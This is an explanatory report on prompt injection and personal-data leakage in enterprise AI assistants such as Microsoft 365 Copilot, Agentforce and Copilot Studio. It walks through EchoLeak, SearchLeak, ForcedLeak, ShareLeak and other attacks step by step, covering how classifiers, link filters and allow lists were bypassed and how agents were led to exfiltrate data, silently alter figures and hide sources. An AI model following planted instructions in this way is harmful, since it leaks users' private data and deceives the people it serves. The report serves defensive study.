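# Prompt injection and personal-data filtering between language models and enterprise data

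## How enterprise data reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Companies now connect such models to their email, documents, customer records and internal software, so that employees can ask questions in plain English and get answers that draw on the company's own files. This connection creates two risks. The first is *prompt injection*, in which someone outside the company writes text containing instructions that the model later reads and follows. The second is a leak of *personal data*, which is information that identifies a person or can be linked to one (US sources call it personally identifiable information, or PII). Personal data can travel with a question to the company that runs the model, into logs, and on to strangers. Companies mostly use filters to guard against planted instructions.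 They use *redaction* to prevent leaks, removing or masking personal data before the text goes any further. Both controls act on the text that flows to the model, so their effectiveness depends largely on the route that text takes.

### One request, from question to stored copy

Microsoft documents in some detail how company data reaches the model behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Suppose a sales manager asks Copilot what a certain customer complained about last month. According to Microsoft, Copilot first searches the company's emails, chats and documents for relevant material, looking only at what the manager has permission to open. Microsoft calls this step grounding, though it is more commonly called retrieval. Copilot then sends the question and the retrieved passages to the model as one prompt, and the model generates a reply, which is returned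 to the app.

The *context window* is all the text the model reads at one step, whoever wrote it. In this case the manager wrote one line, the developers wrote some standing instructions, and the customer wrote much of the rest. The permission check determines whether the manager may read the customer's email, but no step in the sequence determines whether the customer should be able to give the model orders.

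Some assistants only answer questions, while others also let the model make *tool calls*. These are structured requests that ordinary software executes, such as a request to send an email or query a database. An *agent* is a language model that can call tools and read their results in a loop. Each result enters the context window, so an agent tends to take in more outside text the longer it works.

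By the time the manager reads the reply, several copies of the exchange exist. In Copilot Chat, a related product that runs on the same coordinating software, the system stores the prompt and response in the company's mail system before the user sees an answer, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*. If web search is on, the software also sends a few words from the prompt to Bing, which operates outside the boundary where Microsoft keeps business customers' data. Those queries carry no user or company identifier, but their wording can still reveal information. In Microsoft's example, a question about possibly acquiring a firm called Fabrikam leads to searches for Fabrikam's strategy and financials.

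Microsoft keeps the company's copies of Copilot exchanges in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them with eDiscovery tools, which companies use to find evidence for lawsuits and investigations. If the company's policy is to delete the copies after one day, deletion can still take 16 days, and a legal hold suspends it altogether. Microsoft warns that a broad search of the mailbox also returns the Copilot exchanges unless the searcher filters them out.

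A company that builds its own assistant on a provider's API leaves copies of its data with the provider too. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Some features, such as stored conversations, keep content until the customer deletes it. If the model calls a tool on a third party's server, that third party's retention policy applies to the data it receives. Anthropic's standard policy, described in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, is also to delete data within 30 days, with some exceptions. Under its *Covered Models* policy, however, Anthropic now keeps prompts and completions for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and its close relatives, for at least 30 days by default, even when the customer reaches the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

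Providers say they retain prompts because some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI accepts this reason, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated monitoring of content that stays on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer holds. Customers must still qualify for zero retention, and Anthropic's version for its covered models is a temporary arrangement for eligible customers. A company that has not negotiated anything can expect its prompts to stay on another company's servers for about a month.

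### Instructions and data in one stream

Everything in the context window reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably determine whether an instruction matters from its source.

Developers use special markers to label parts of the text a model processes, such as the user's turn and a tool's result, and train the model to give tool results less authority than the user. However, the model does not reliably follow these labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect which label surrounded a passage. The training data placed identical web text inside each of five labels, so the classifiers could learn only the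 effect of the label. In a short conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. The model infers who is speaking from the style of the text, which an attacker controls. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

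Until recently, how to define a proper separation of instructions from data was an open question. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition and a way to estimate, from a model's answers alone, how much separation it achieves.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, into a field such as a username box. A careless program pastes it into a query, and the database executes it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name and pointed to the well-known fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it and sends the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that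 would also take instructions and data as separate inputs. One OpenAI model of the time already had two such fields, but injected text in the data field still worked. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separating the inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing model designs.

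*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two gives security teams the wrong expectation. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, and a parameterised query enforces that existing distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Training it to prefer the developer's instructions, or marking some passages as data, imposes a distinction on a technology that lacks one. A team that treats prompt injection like SQL injection will expect a fix, and may buy a product that promises one.

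David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but if they cannot fix this weakness in a language model, they have to limit what the model can do. At worst, an attacker could do as much damage through an assistant as they could with direct access to its tools. David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads a stranger's email should be able to do no more than the company would let the stranger do. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

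David C argues that the risk of prompt injection may never fall to zero, as the risk of SQL injection effectively does with parameterised queries. A model could still ignore nearly every injection, and he recommends measures that lower the risk.

### Direct and indirect injection

Willison coined the name in response to a direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the application and the developer is usually the one harmed. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence that told it to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, and it printed the taunt. Days after Willison's post, users got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot to produce a threat against the US president. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where a user talks a model out of its safety rules. He complains that developers who confuse the two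 decide that an embarrassing answer is the model vendor's problem and stop worrying.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into content that the model retrieves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, noting that earlier work had assumed the user was malicious. In their attacks, the attacker leaves text on a web page, in a code repository or in an email, and the victim is the user whose assistant retrieves it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read the page a user had open, including text invisible to the user. The NCSC gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the application.

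For a company's assistant, indirect injection is the greater worry because anyone can email an employee, while few employees want to steal data from their own mailbox. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that such an attack may need no input from the user and that defending against it is ongoing work.

Attackers do plant such text on public web pages, though so far mostly without much skill. For *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google analysts searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They looked for popular injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fit the page around it, and checked the remainder by hand. They needed these checks because most of the initial matches came from articles and teaching material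 about prompt injection. The remaining injections included pranks, site owners' attempts to steer AI summaries of their pages, businesses' attempts to get recommended, and text meant to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were malicious and aimed at stealing data or deleting the user's files. Google found few signs of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025, and many of the malicious pages looked like the work of individuals experimenting. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

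That percentage is hard to interpret because Google gave no absolute counts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does give counts, which cover all planted instructions, including harmless ones. It reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed four fifths of the injections on their own sites. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, when smaller models read a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

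Both studies started from known phrases, so they miss novel wording, and neither covers email. The lack of email is a large gap here because someone who wants a particular company's data can send instructions directly in a message to an employee and has little reason to post them on a public page.

### Three conditions for theft, two controls

Willison lists three conditions that together allow an injected instruction to cause data theft: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. The transfer of private data to an outsider is called *exfiltration*. It can happen through any tool that makes a web request, or through loading an image or showing the user a link to click, because the address itself can carry the stolen text. A mailbox alone supplies both private data and untrusted content. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft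 365 Copilot, exploited all three conditions.

Willison's list covers only data theft. An injection can make an agent delete records or approve a payment without a channel for sending data out, as long as the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that can take that action.

An *injection filter* is a classifier or sanitiser that defends against outsiders by inspecting text for injected instructions before the agent reads it. It addresses the untrusted-content condition in Willison's list by reducing the number of injected instructions, if it works, though the outside text still comes in. It does not protect the copies in a log. A harmless complaint containing a home address and a medical detail passes the filter, as it should, and the provider then stores it for the 30-day retention period.

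Redaction software removes personal data from a prompt, sometimes leaving a placeholder where a name stood. This protects the data from people who obtain the prompt afterwards, such as the provider and its staff, a thief who breaks into the logs, or the other side in a lawsuit. It also gives some help against injection, because an agent cannot be tricked into sending out a phone number it never received. But an agent with a database tool can fetch the number unless the company also redacts what its tools return. Redacting personal data also does not remove commercial secrets, such as confidential information about a company like Fabrikam.

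Neither control restricts how data can leave the system. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he lists once they were reported, usually by closing the exfiltration route.

The two controls can also conflict with ordinary security practice. David C advises companies to consider logging the model's full input and output, along with its tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. These logs help against outside attackers, but they also create another full copy of the data that redaction is supposed to keep from spreading.

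### Measuring attacks, usefulness and detection

Tests of agents mainly report two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Clean utility* is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses this term, while *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment, calls it benign utility. Both numbers are needed because a filter that blocks all incoming mail has an attack success rate of zero but leaves the assistant unable to do its job.

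Two other measures apply to detectors of personal data. *Recall* is the share of the personal data items present that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of the items it flags that are personal data. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Suppose a company gives its assistant 50 ordinary tasks and 200 attacks. The assistant completes 40 of the tasks and carries out the attacker's goal 10 times, so clean utility is 80% and the attack success rate is 5%. The test prompts contain 100 items of personal data. A detector flags 90 strings, of which 72 are personal data, so recall is 72% (72 of 100), precision is 80% (72 of 90), and F1 is about 76%. The 28 missed items go to the provider, and the 18 false alarms may remove words the model needed for its answer. F1 gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but a company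 with medical records in its mail probably would not.

The 5% figure may also be misleading, because an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an outsider who sent 50 emails would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison similarly criticizes products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. Real attempts are not independent, and a message that failed once may well fail again, but the sender can change the message. An *adaptive attacker* revises the attack after seeing whether earlier attempts succeeded. *AgentDojo* approximates one by running several attacks on each case and counting the case as lost if any of them succeeds.

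## Data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft that an outsider could pull private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Microsoft finished a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published the attack in June under the name EchoLeak. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had controls at almost every point along the attack's path, and the researchers explained how they got past each one.

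### EchoLeak, from the email to the theft

Anyone could send the email from any account. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. The attack passed Copilot's permission check because employees may read their own mail.

The email then had to appear in Copilot's search results. Retrieval systems typically convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places passages with similar meanings close together. They then return the passages closest to the question. A short email has a single embedding, so it appears only for questions close to it. Ravia assumed for simplicity that Copilot works this way and looked for a way to match a wider range of questions. Changing a few characters in a text, such as replacing an s with a 5, could move its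 embedding a long way while a model could presumably still read it. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 is the closest possible match. This was lower than the similarity between the phrases "greeting card messages" and "exploring philosophy of science".

Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it wrote one long email with sections presented as guides to onboarding, HR questions, leave and other topics, and repeated the same instructions in every section. If the search splits long messages into pieces, an employee's question about any of these topics may retrieve one of the pieces. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but does not say how often.

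The next defense was Microsoft's injection filter, a set of classifiers for what the company calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). Aim Labs got past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of training data, since real injections can take any topic, tone or language. More data may not fully solve the problem, because ordinary business mail is full of instructions to the recipient, and a classifier strict enough to catch this email would probably also stop a good deal of legitimate mail. Aim Labs needed only one phrasing that worked, and an adaptive attacker could try many.

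Once the email's text was in the context window with the employee's own material, its instructions directed the model to choose the most sensitive information there and build it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. In David C's terms, the model acts as a confused deputy. Ravia names no control that the attack had to defeat at this step. The data at risk included the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's files and mail, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

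The attacker still needed a way to receive the data, since only employees can see Copilot's answers. The simplest way is a link with the stolen text in its address, which the attacker's server records when someone opens the link. To prevent this, Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the common way of writing a link in Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat assistants use for formatting. It missed links written in another Markdown form, which puts a label in the sentence and the label's address on a separate line.

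Unlike a link, which the user must click, an image loads automatically in the browser. Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as for links, so the same oversight let an image through. The browser refused the request, however, because of the page's *content security policy*, a list that tells the browser which domains it may load images and other material from. The attacker's domain was not on Copilot's list.

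The researchers checked the domains the policy allowed, most of which belonged to Microsoft. SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could fetch an outside address on a page's behalf, but only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Microsoft Teams had a similar feature without this condition. The browser requested an "image" from Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server then requested the attacker's address with the stolen text in it. The content security policy did not prevent this because it restricts only the browser's requests, not what an approved server does afterwards.

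Copilot normally lists the sources behind an answer, which might have revealed the email to the user. The email therefore included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot followed that instruction.

Aim Labs calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs is part of Aim Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack and so had a reason to present the finding dramatically. There seems to be little dispute about the flaw itself. Microsoft patched it and confirmed that no customers were affected. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, also describes how someone without an account could steal data remotely with a single email.

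### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes another way to steal data from the same product. The attack begins with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a search query as part of its address, so a link can open the page with the query already filled in. Copilot treated that query as a prompt and ran it at once. An attacker could therefore put a prompt in a link and send it by any channel, and the prompt would run after a single click by the employee.

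Unlike in EchoLeak, Copilot received the attacker's text in the place where the user's own question belongs, rather than retrieving it from a mailbox or a document. A classifier that inspects only retrieved content would therefore not have checked it. Varonis had already found the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it named Reprompt, and was surprised that it still worked in the enterprise version.

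The injected prompt told Copilot to find an email and write its title into an image address. Microsoft had a control for this as well. It wrapped Copilot's output in a code block, which makes the browser display an image instruction as text instead of carrying it out. However, Copilot displays answers as it writes them, and the wrapper was added only when the answer was complete. By then, the browser had already requested the image.

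As before, the content security policy blocked the attacker's own domain, but an approved domain, this time Bing's, passed the request along. When someone uses Bing's search-by-image feature, Bing's servers fetch the picture from whatever address they are given, so the attacker supplied an address containing the email's title. Bing's domain was on the list of approved image sources that Aim Labs had published a year earlier, and it was still approved after Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak chain.

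Varonis points out that email titles often contain one-time login codes, and its demonstration shows one being stolen. Copilot can search everything the employee is allowed to open, so calendars and files were also within reach. The Next Web reported that Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. The numerical scores are more moderate, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

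Varonis says that Microsoft has patched the chain. It advises developers to sanitize output when it is displayed and to look for any approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. It also tells employees to inspect links before clicking, which seems less useful when the link does lead to Microsoft. Varonis has since found another leak through a crafted link, CoSnitch, which Microsoft patched in August 2026 according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor.

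### Instructions that copy themselves between Word documents

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both needed a way to send data out, which gives a vendor something specific to block. *Context Collapse, Part 3*, which Håkon Måløy published on his blog En Klype Salt on 28 July 2026, describes an attack that doesn't need one because it only changes documents. An attacker hides instructions in a document, and an employee later uses that document as source material when drafting with Copilot in Word.

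In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a report and copied the hidden instructions into the finished file in white eight-point text, without mentioning either change. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) explains that Word strips colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so the model received the hidden instructions in the same form as visible text. The instructions presented the copying and concealment as necessary for tracking sources and keeping the document readable.

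The altered report could then spread the attack. When Måløy started a new drafting session with only the affected first-quarter report attached, Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the instructions again. The instructions now came from an internal report instead of the outsider's file, which makes them harder to trace and may also defeat a control that treats only external documents as untrusted.

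The attack spreads only when an employee runs Copilot on a file that carries the instructions, although the employee need not choose the file. In one test, Work IQ, the component that selects sources for Copilot, searched the user's OneDrive and picked the malicious market analysis, which was outside the folder that held the other sources. Måløy withheld the full text of his instructions, and his disclosure reports no use of the technique by real attackers.

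Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour at the end of the month and released a new editing experience for Copilot in Word on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy verified that his original wording no longer worked, but he got the attack through the same day with a different task. Microsoft's second fix, on 14 July, replaced the underlying model with GPT-5.5. A day later the attack worked, copying included, on the newer GPT-5.6, and it still worked on the day he published. In a passage in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), Måløy grants that each fix made the attack harder, because he had to alter his instructions. His results show that the attack can succeed, not how often it does. A newer model may well resist more attempts, but one success is enough to harm a company whose quarterly figures come out halved.

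Måløy argues that a model has to process an attacker's text to judge it, so "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." He concludes that blocking particular wordings cannot remove the whole class of attack. Microsoft came close to agreeing in a June post about AI memory, which The Hacker News quotes: "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." Microsoft recommends using deterministic systems, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules, to control what a model's memory can reach. It also says that its injection classifiers may not be available in every Copilot scenario. Måløy can offer customers only precautions, such as reading a source document before giving it to Copilot and checking the result before sharing it, but white text on a white page is easy to miss in both.

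### Controlling where requests can go

Fixed rules are easier to apply to data theft than to a falsified report, because stolen data has to reach the attacker through a request that software can examine. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of his three conditions to remove. Security researchers have known about the image trick since at least 2023, when Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* described it in Claude. Microsoft had already fixed it in Bing Chat, Anthropic had just fixed it in Claude, and OpenAI had declined to fix it in ChatGPT.

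The usual control is an allow list of domains, which the browser can enforce through a content security policy. A tool that opens web pages can have its own list. Copilot's list could be bypassed through Teams and Bing, which forwarded requests to other domains. In Superhuman, an email client with a built-in assistant, an approved domain stored the data itself.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes the attack, which the security company reported in December 2025. A user asks the assistant to summarise recent mail, and one of the messages, which the user need not have opened, contains an injection. Superhuman's policy let the browser load images from the domain that hosts Google Docs and Google Forms. A form's owner can create a link that submits a completed answer as soon as someone opens it. The injection made the assistant fill in such a link with the contents of the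 user's emails and present it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the response. One answer from the assistant leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40. The leaked emails included financial, legal and medical information.

The same assistant could also open web pages at any address to answer questions. An injection could instruct it to visit the attacker's site with private text in the address, so the attacker did not need Google, and the restriction on images did not apply. A company that carefully checks one way for data to leave can easily overlook another. For example, an agent with an email tool may be able to send the data as a message.

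Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on the first working day after the report and deployed a patch the next day. PromptArmor later used the same Google Forms route against OpenAI's Codex, where an email containing injected instructions caused the agent to leak the messages it was sorting.

Willison has collected other allow-list failures. The default allow list in Google's Antigravity coding tool included a site that lets anyone create an address and read the requests sent to it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, so PromptArmor's injection gave the agent the attacker's API key and had it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list, and researchers registered the domain.

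An allow list records which domains a company trusts. In most of these cases the company was right to trust the domain's owner, but the owner's server offered services that a stranger could use to steal data. These were ordinary services, such as forwarding a request, storing a form response or accepting an upload, and a large domain may offer hundreds of them. Willison recommends approving only domains that cannot be used to send data out, though he admits that this is tricky. Approving one specific service, such as the folder that holds the company's own logos, instead of a whole domain would at least help.

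### Addresses the model did not write

Anthropic set a stricter rule for web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages. Claude could not open an address it had composed itself. An instruction to add the user's name to the end of an address and visit it would always fail, however persuasive it was, because ordinary code made the decision rather than the model. Ayush Paul, a computer science student at Berkeley, first tried this, and the tool blocked it.

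Paul (2026) worked out in *The Memory Heist* that Claude could fetch an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or it appeared as a link on a page Claude had already fetched. The last condition let Claude click through a site as a person would, but a site's owner decides which links appear on it. Paul built a page with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to another page of letter links, which his server generated on request. When he asked Claude to spell his name by following links, his server logged one more letter with each request until it had all of "ayush-paul".

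In that trial Claude was doing what its user had asked. To steal data, Paul had to make Claude do the same for a stranger. Plain commands were unreliable, so he disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a check by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated traffic. On the page he claimed that AI assistants now had to identify their user, and that they had to do so one letter at a time because of the limits of web_fetch. The site showed this only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened it would see nothing odd. The attack obtained the user's name, employer and home town from Claude's memory, which summarises past conversations.

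Paul's route leaked data slowly. If a page offers *k* links, choosing one conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, and *n* choices in a row convey at most *n* log₂ *k*. Paul's pages offered 27 links, for the letters and a hyphen, so each request carried up to about 4.75 bits. Ten requests were enough for his name, and sixteen requests to pages with ten links each would deliver a payment card number. Whole emails would take thousands of page loads, whereas Superhuman's assistant leaked them in one. A rule like Anthropic's therefore limits the damage considerably even when someone finds a flaw in it, but short facts such as passwords and security answers can still get out.

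Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally and paid no bounty. Willison reports that Anthropic has since fixed it by no longer letting web_fetch follow links from pages it has fetched. In principle, an attacker who owned two pages in a set of search results could still learn one bit of information from which page Claude opened.

Developers who use web_fetch through Anthropic's API can also restrict it to chosen domains. The restriction matters because business applications often paste outside text, such as a customer's email, into the part of the prompt reserved for the user. When Willison examined the API version in 2025, it treated every address in that part as supplied by the user, so an address planted in the email would have passed the check.

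### What a search of outgoing text can catch

Some companies filter outgoing text for names, phone numbers and account numbers rather than restrict where it can go. Such a filter might have caught the Superhuman theft, which sent whole emails as readable text in a URL, if it had checked image URLs as well as the visible answer. The filter must also run before the browser acts on the text. In SearchLeak, a check on the finished answer would have found the stolen title only after Bing had passed it on.

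Paul's method is much harder to catch. A filter that examined each request separately would have seen "a", then "ay", then "ayu", none of which looks like personal data. It might have recognised the complete name in the last address, but by then the attacker had every letter but one. The attacker could easily prevent even that by using the names of coffee blends as links instead of letters, with a list on the attacker's server matching each blend to a letter. The requests would then contain no personal data, even taken together, but the attacker could still read the name.

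Any filter of this type has the same weakness if an attacker can get the model to encode what it sends, for example by spelling out a number in words, translating a sentence or replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. The filter would also miss a commercial secret that contains no name or number. Searching outgoing text helps against accidental disclosure and careless attackers, but a company has to rely on limiting the destinations and the number of choices the model can make to defend against anyone who designs the encoding.

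### A leak with no attacker

Early in 2026 Copilot read confidential emails without a prompt injection. Companies can label messages "confidential", for example, and set data-loss prevention rules that keep labelled messages away from Copilot. On 21 January Microsoft identified a fault that made Copilot Chat ignore those rules, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The assistant summarised labelled messages in users' Sent and Drafts folders. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* places the fault in the chat's "work" tab.

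An error in the code caused the fault. Microsoft told the BBC that it had fixed the problem and that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*). According to a notice on an IT support site of NHS England, the English health service, the processed emails had remained visible only to their authors and no patient data had been exposed.

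So the harm appears to have been small, but Microsoft had promised customers that Copilot would not process these messages even when the user could open them. While the fault lasted, confidential text could enter the context window, where an attack like SearchLeak could have reached it. Customers had configured their rules correctly and could do nothing about the fault.

Microsoft now uses similar rules against injection. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to stop Copilot from drawing on external emails, according to Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). The option is in preview and off by default. Microsoft's customer notice *Data Loss Prevention* also lists external email among the content that these rules can withhold. If the option had existed and worked in early 2025, it would have kept the EchoLeak email from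 the model, whatever the email's wording. It would not have affected SearchLeak, which arrived in a link. Many companies will not want to turn the option on, because Copilot needs to read a customer's emails to tell a sales manager what that customer complained about last month.

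## From a web form to an unauthorised tool call

The setting that keeps external email away from Copilot does not protect an agent that reads a form on a company's public website, because the form is meant for strangers and the agent has to process what they write. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed in several products that text entered in a form, a support ticket or a shared file could make an agent take actions that the person who wrote the text was not authorised to take.

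### ForcedLeak: instructions in a sales lead

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers and prospective customers (leads). Its Agentforce product lets companies build agents that work on those records. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, a feature called Web-to-Lead creates a public web form for outsiders such as conference attendees, and each submission becomes a lead in the CRM.

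Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, began by checking whether an Agentforce agent would stick to sales. Dataconomy reports that the team asked it what colour red and yellow make, and it answered "Orange". Answering a harmless question is weak evidence that the agent would hand over customer records, but Noma concluded that nothing confined the agent to its subject.

The team then wrote instructions into the form's Description field. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the new lead, as a salesperson would with any lead. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, the agent then carried out both the employee's request and the outsider's instructions. It searched the CRM for lead information and put what it found into the address of an image. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but it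 still allowed the expired domain. Noma bought that domain for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, and its server logged the lead data.

Noma reported the attack on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. In between, Salesforce took back the domain and, as Willison describes, corrected its content security policy. It also introduced a list of trusted URLs, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that Agentforce and Salesforce's Einstein agents can no longer send output to an address outside that list. These changes blocked the route by which data left, but the agent still read the form and could still look up other people's records while doing so.

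### PipeLeak and ShareLeak: sending the data by email

In April 2026, Capsule Security, another company that studies agents, published two attacks in which the agent emailed the data to the attacker. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both.

Like ForcedLeak, PipeLeak starts when an attacker puts instructions in a public Agentforce lead form and an employee later asks the agent to review the lead. The agent then calls GetLeadsInformation, a function that returns CRM records, and emails the records to an outside address. Capsule obtained many leads from a single submission, and Claw Times reports that Capsule found no limit on the volume. The trusted URL list did not stop the attack because the agent could send email without opening a URL.

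ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. An attacker could enter text in an ordinary field of a SharePoint form, such as "comments". Copilot Studio put this text in the same prompt as the agent's standing instructions, and Capsule worded the comment so that the model treated it as instructions from the developer. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in the SharePoint lists it could reach, and sent them out through Outlook.

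A company can set a Copilot Studio agent to run whenever a form arrives, so ShareLeak did not need an employee to ask the agent a question. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, and the score's components show that an attacker needs no account and no action by a user.

Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious in Capsule's tests, but the data left anyway. Microsoft's data-loss prevention rules did not trigger, according to Claw Times, which relies on reporting by VentureBeat. The email went out through a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised.

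Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026 with no action needed from customers. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-21520*, classifies it as command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters before text becomes part of a command. David C warns that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection can lead people to expect a complete fix, and this label can encourage the same expectation.

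The route was not new either. In July 2025 Zenity Labs built a replica of a prominent Copilot Studio agent made by the consultancy McKinsey and emailed it a prompt injection. The replica replied to the attacker with customer data from Salesforce. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report sobering, although it generally distrusts security researchers' reports because so many exaggerate.

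### Why the access check sees nothing wrong

In all of these attacks, the permission checks worked. The CRM confirmed that the agent could read leads, and Outlook confirmed that it could send mail. Either system would have refused a stranger who asked it directly.

When the model requests lead records, the software receives a function name, the values to pass to it and the credentials of an account, which belongs either to the employee who asked the question or to the agent itself. Nothing in the call records who wrote the sentence that led the model to make it. An access check can only test whether the account may access the data, and here the account was authorised to do so. This makes the agent the confused deputy that David C describes.

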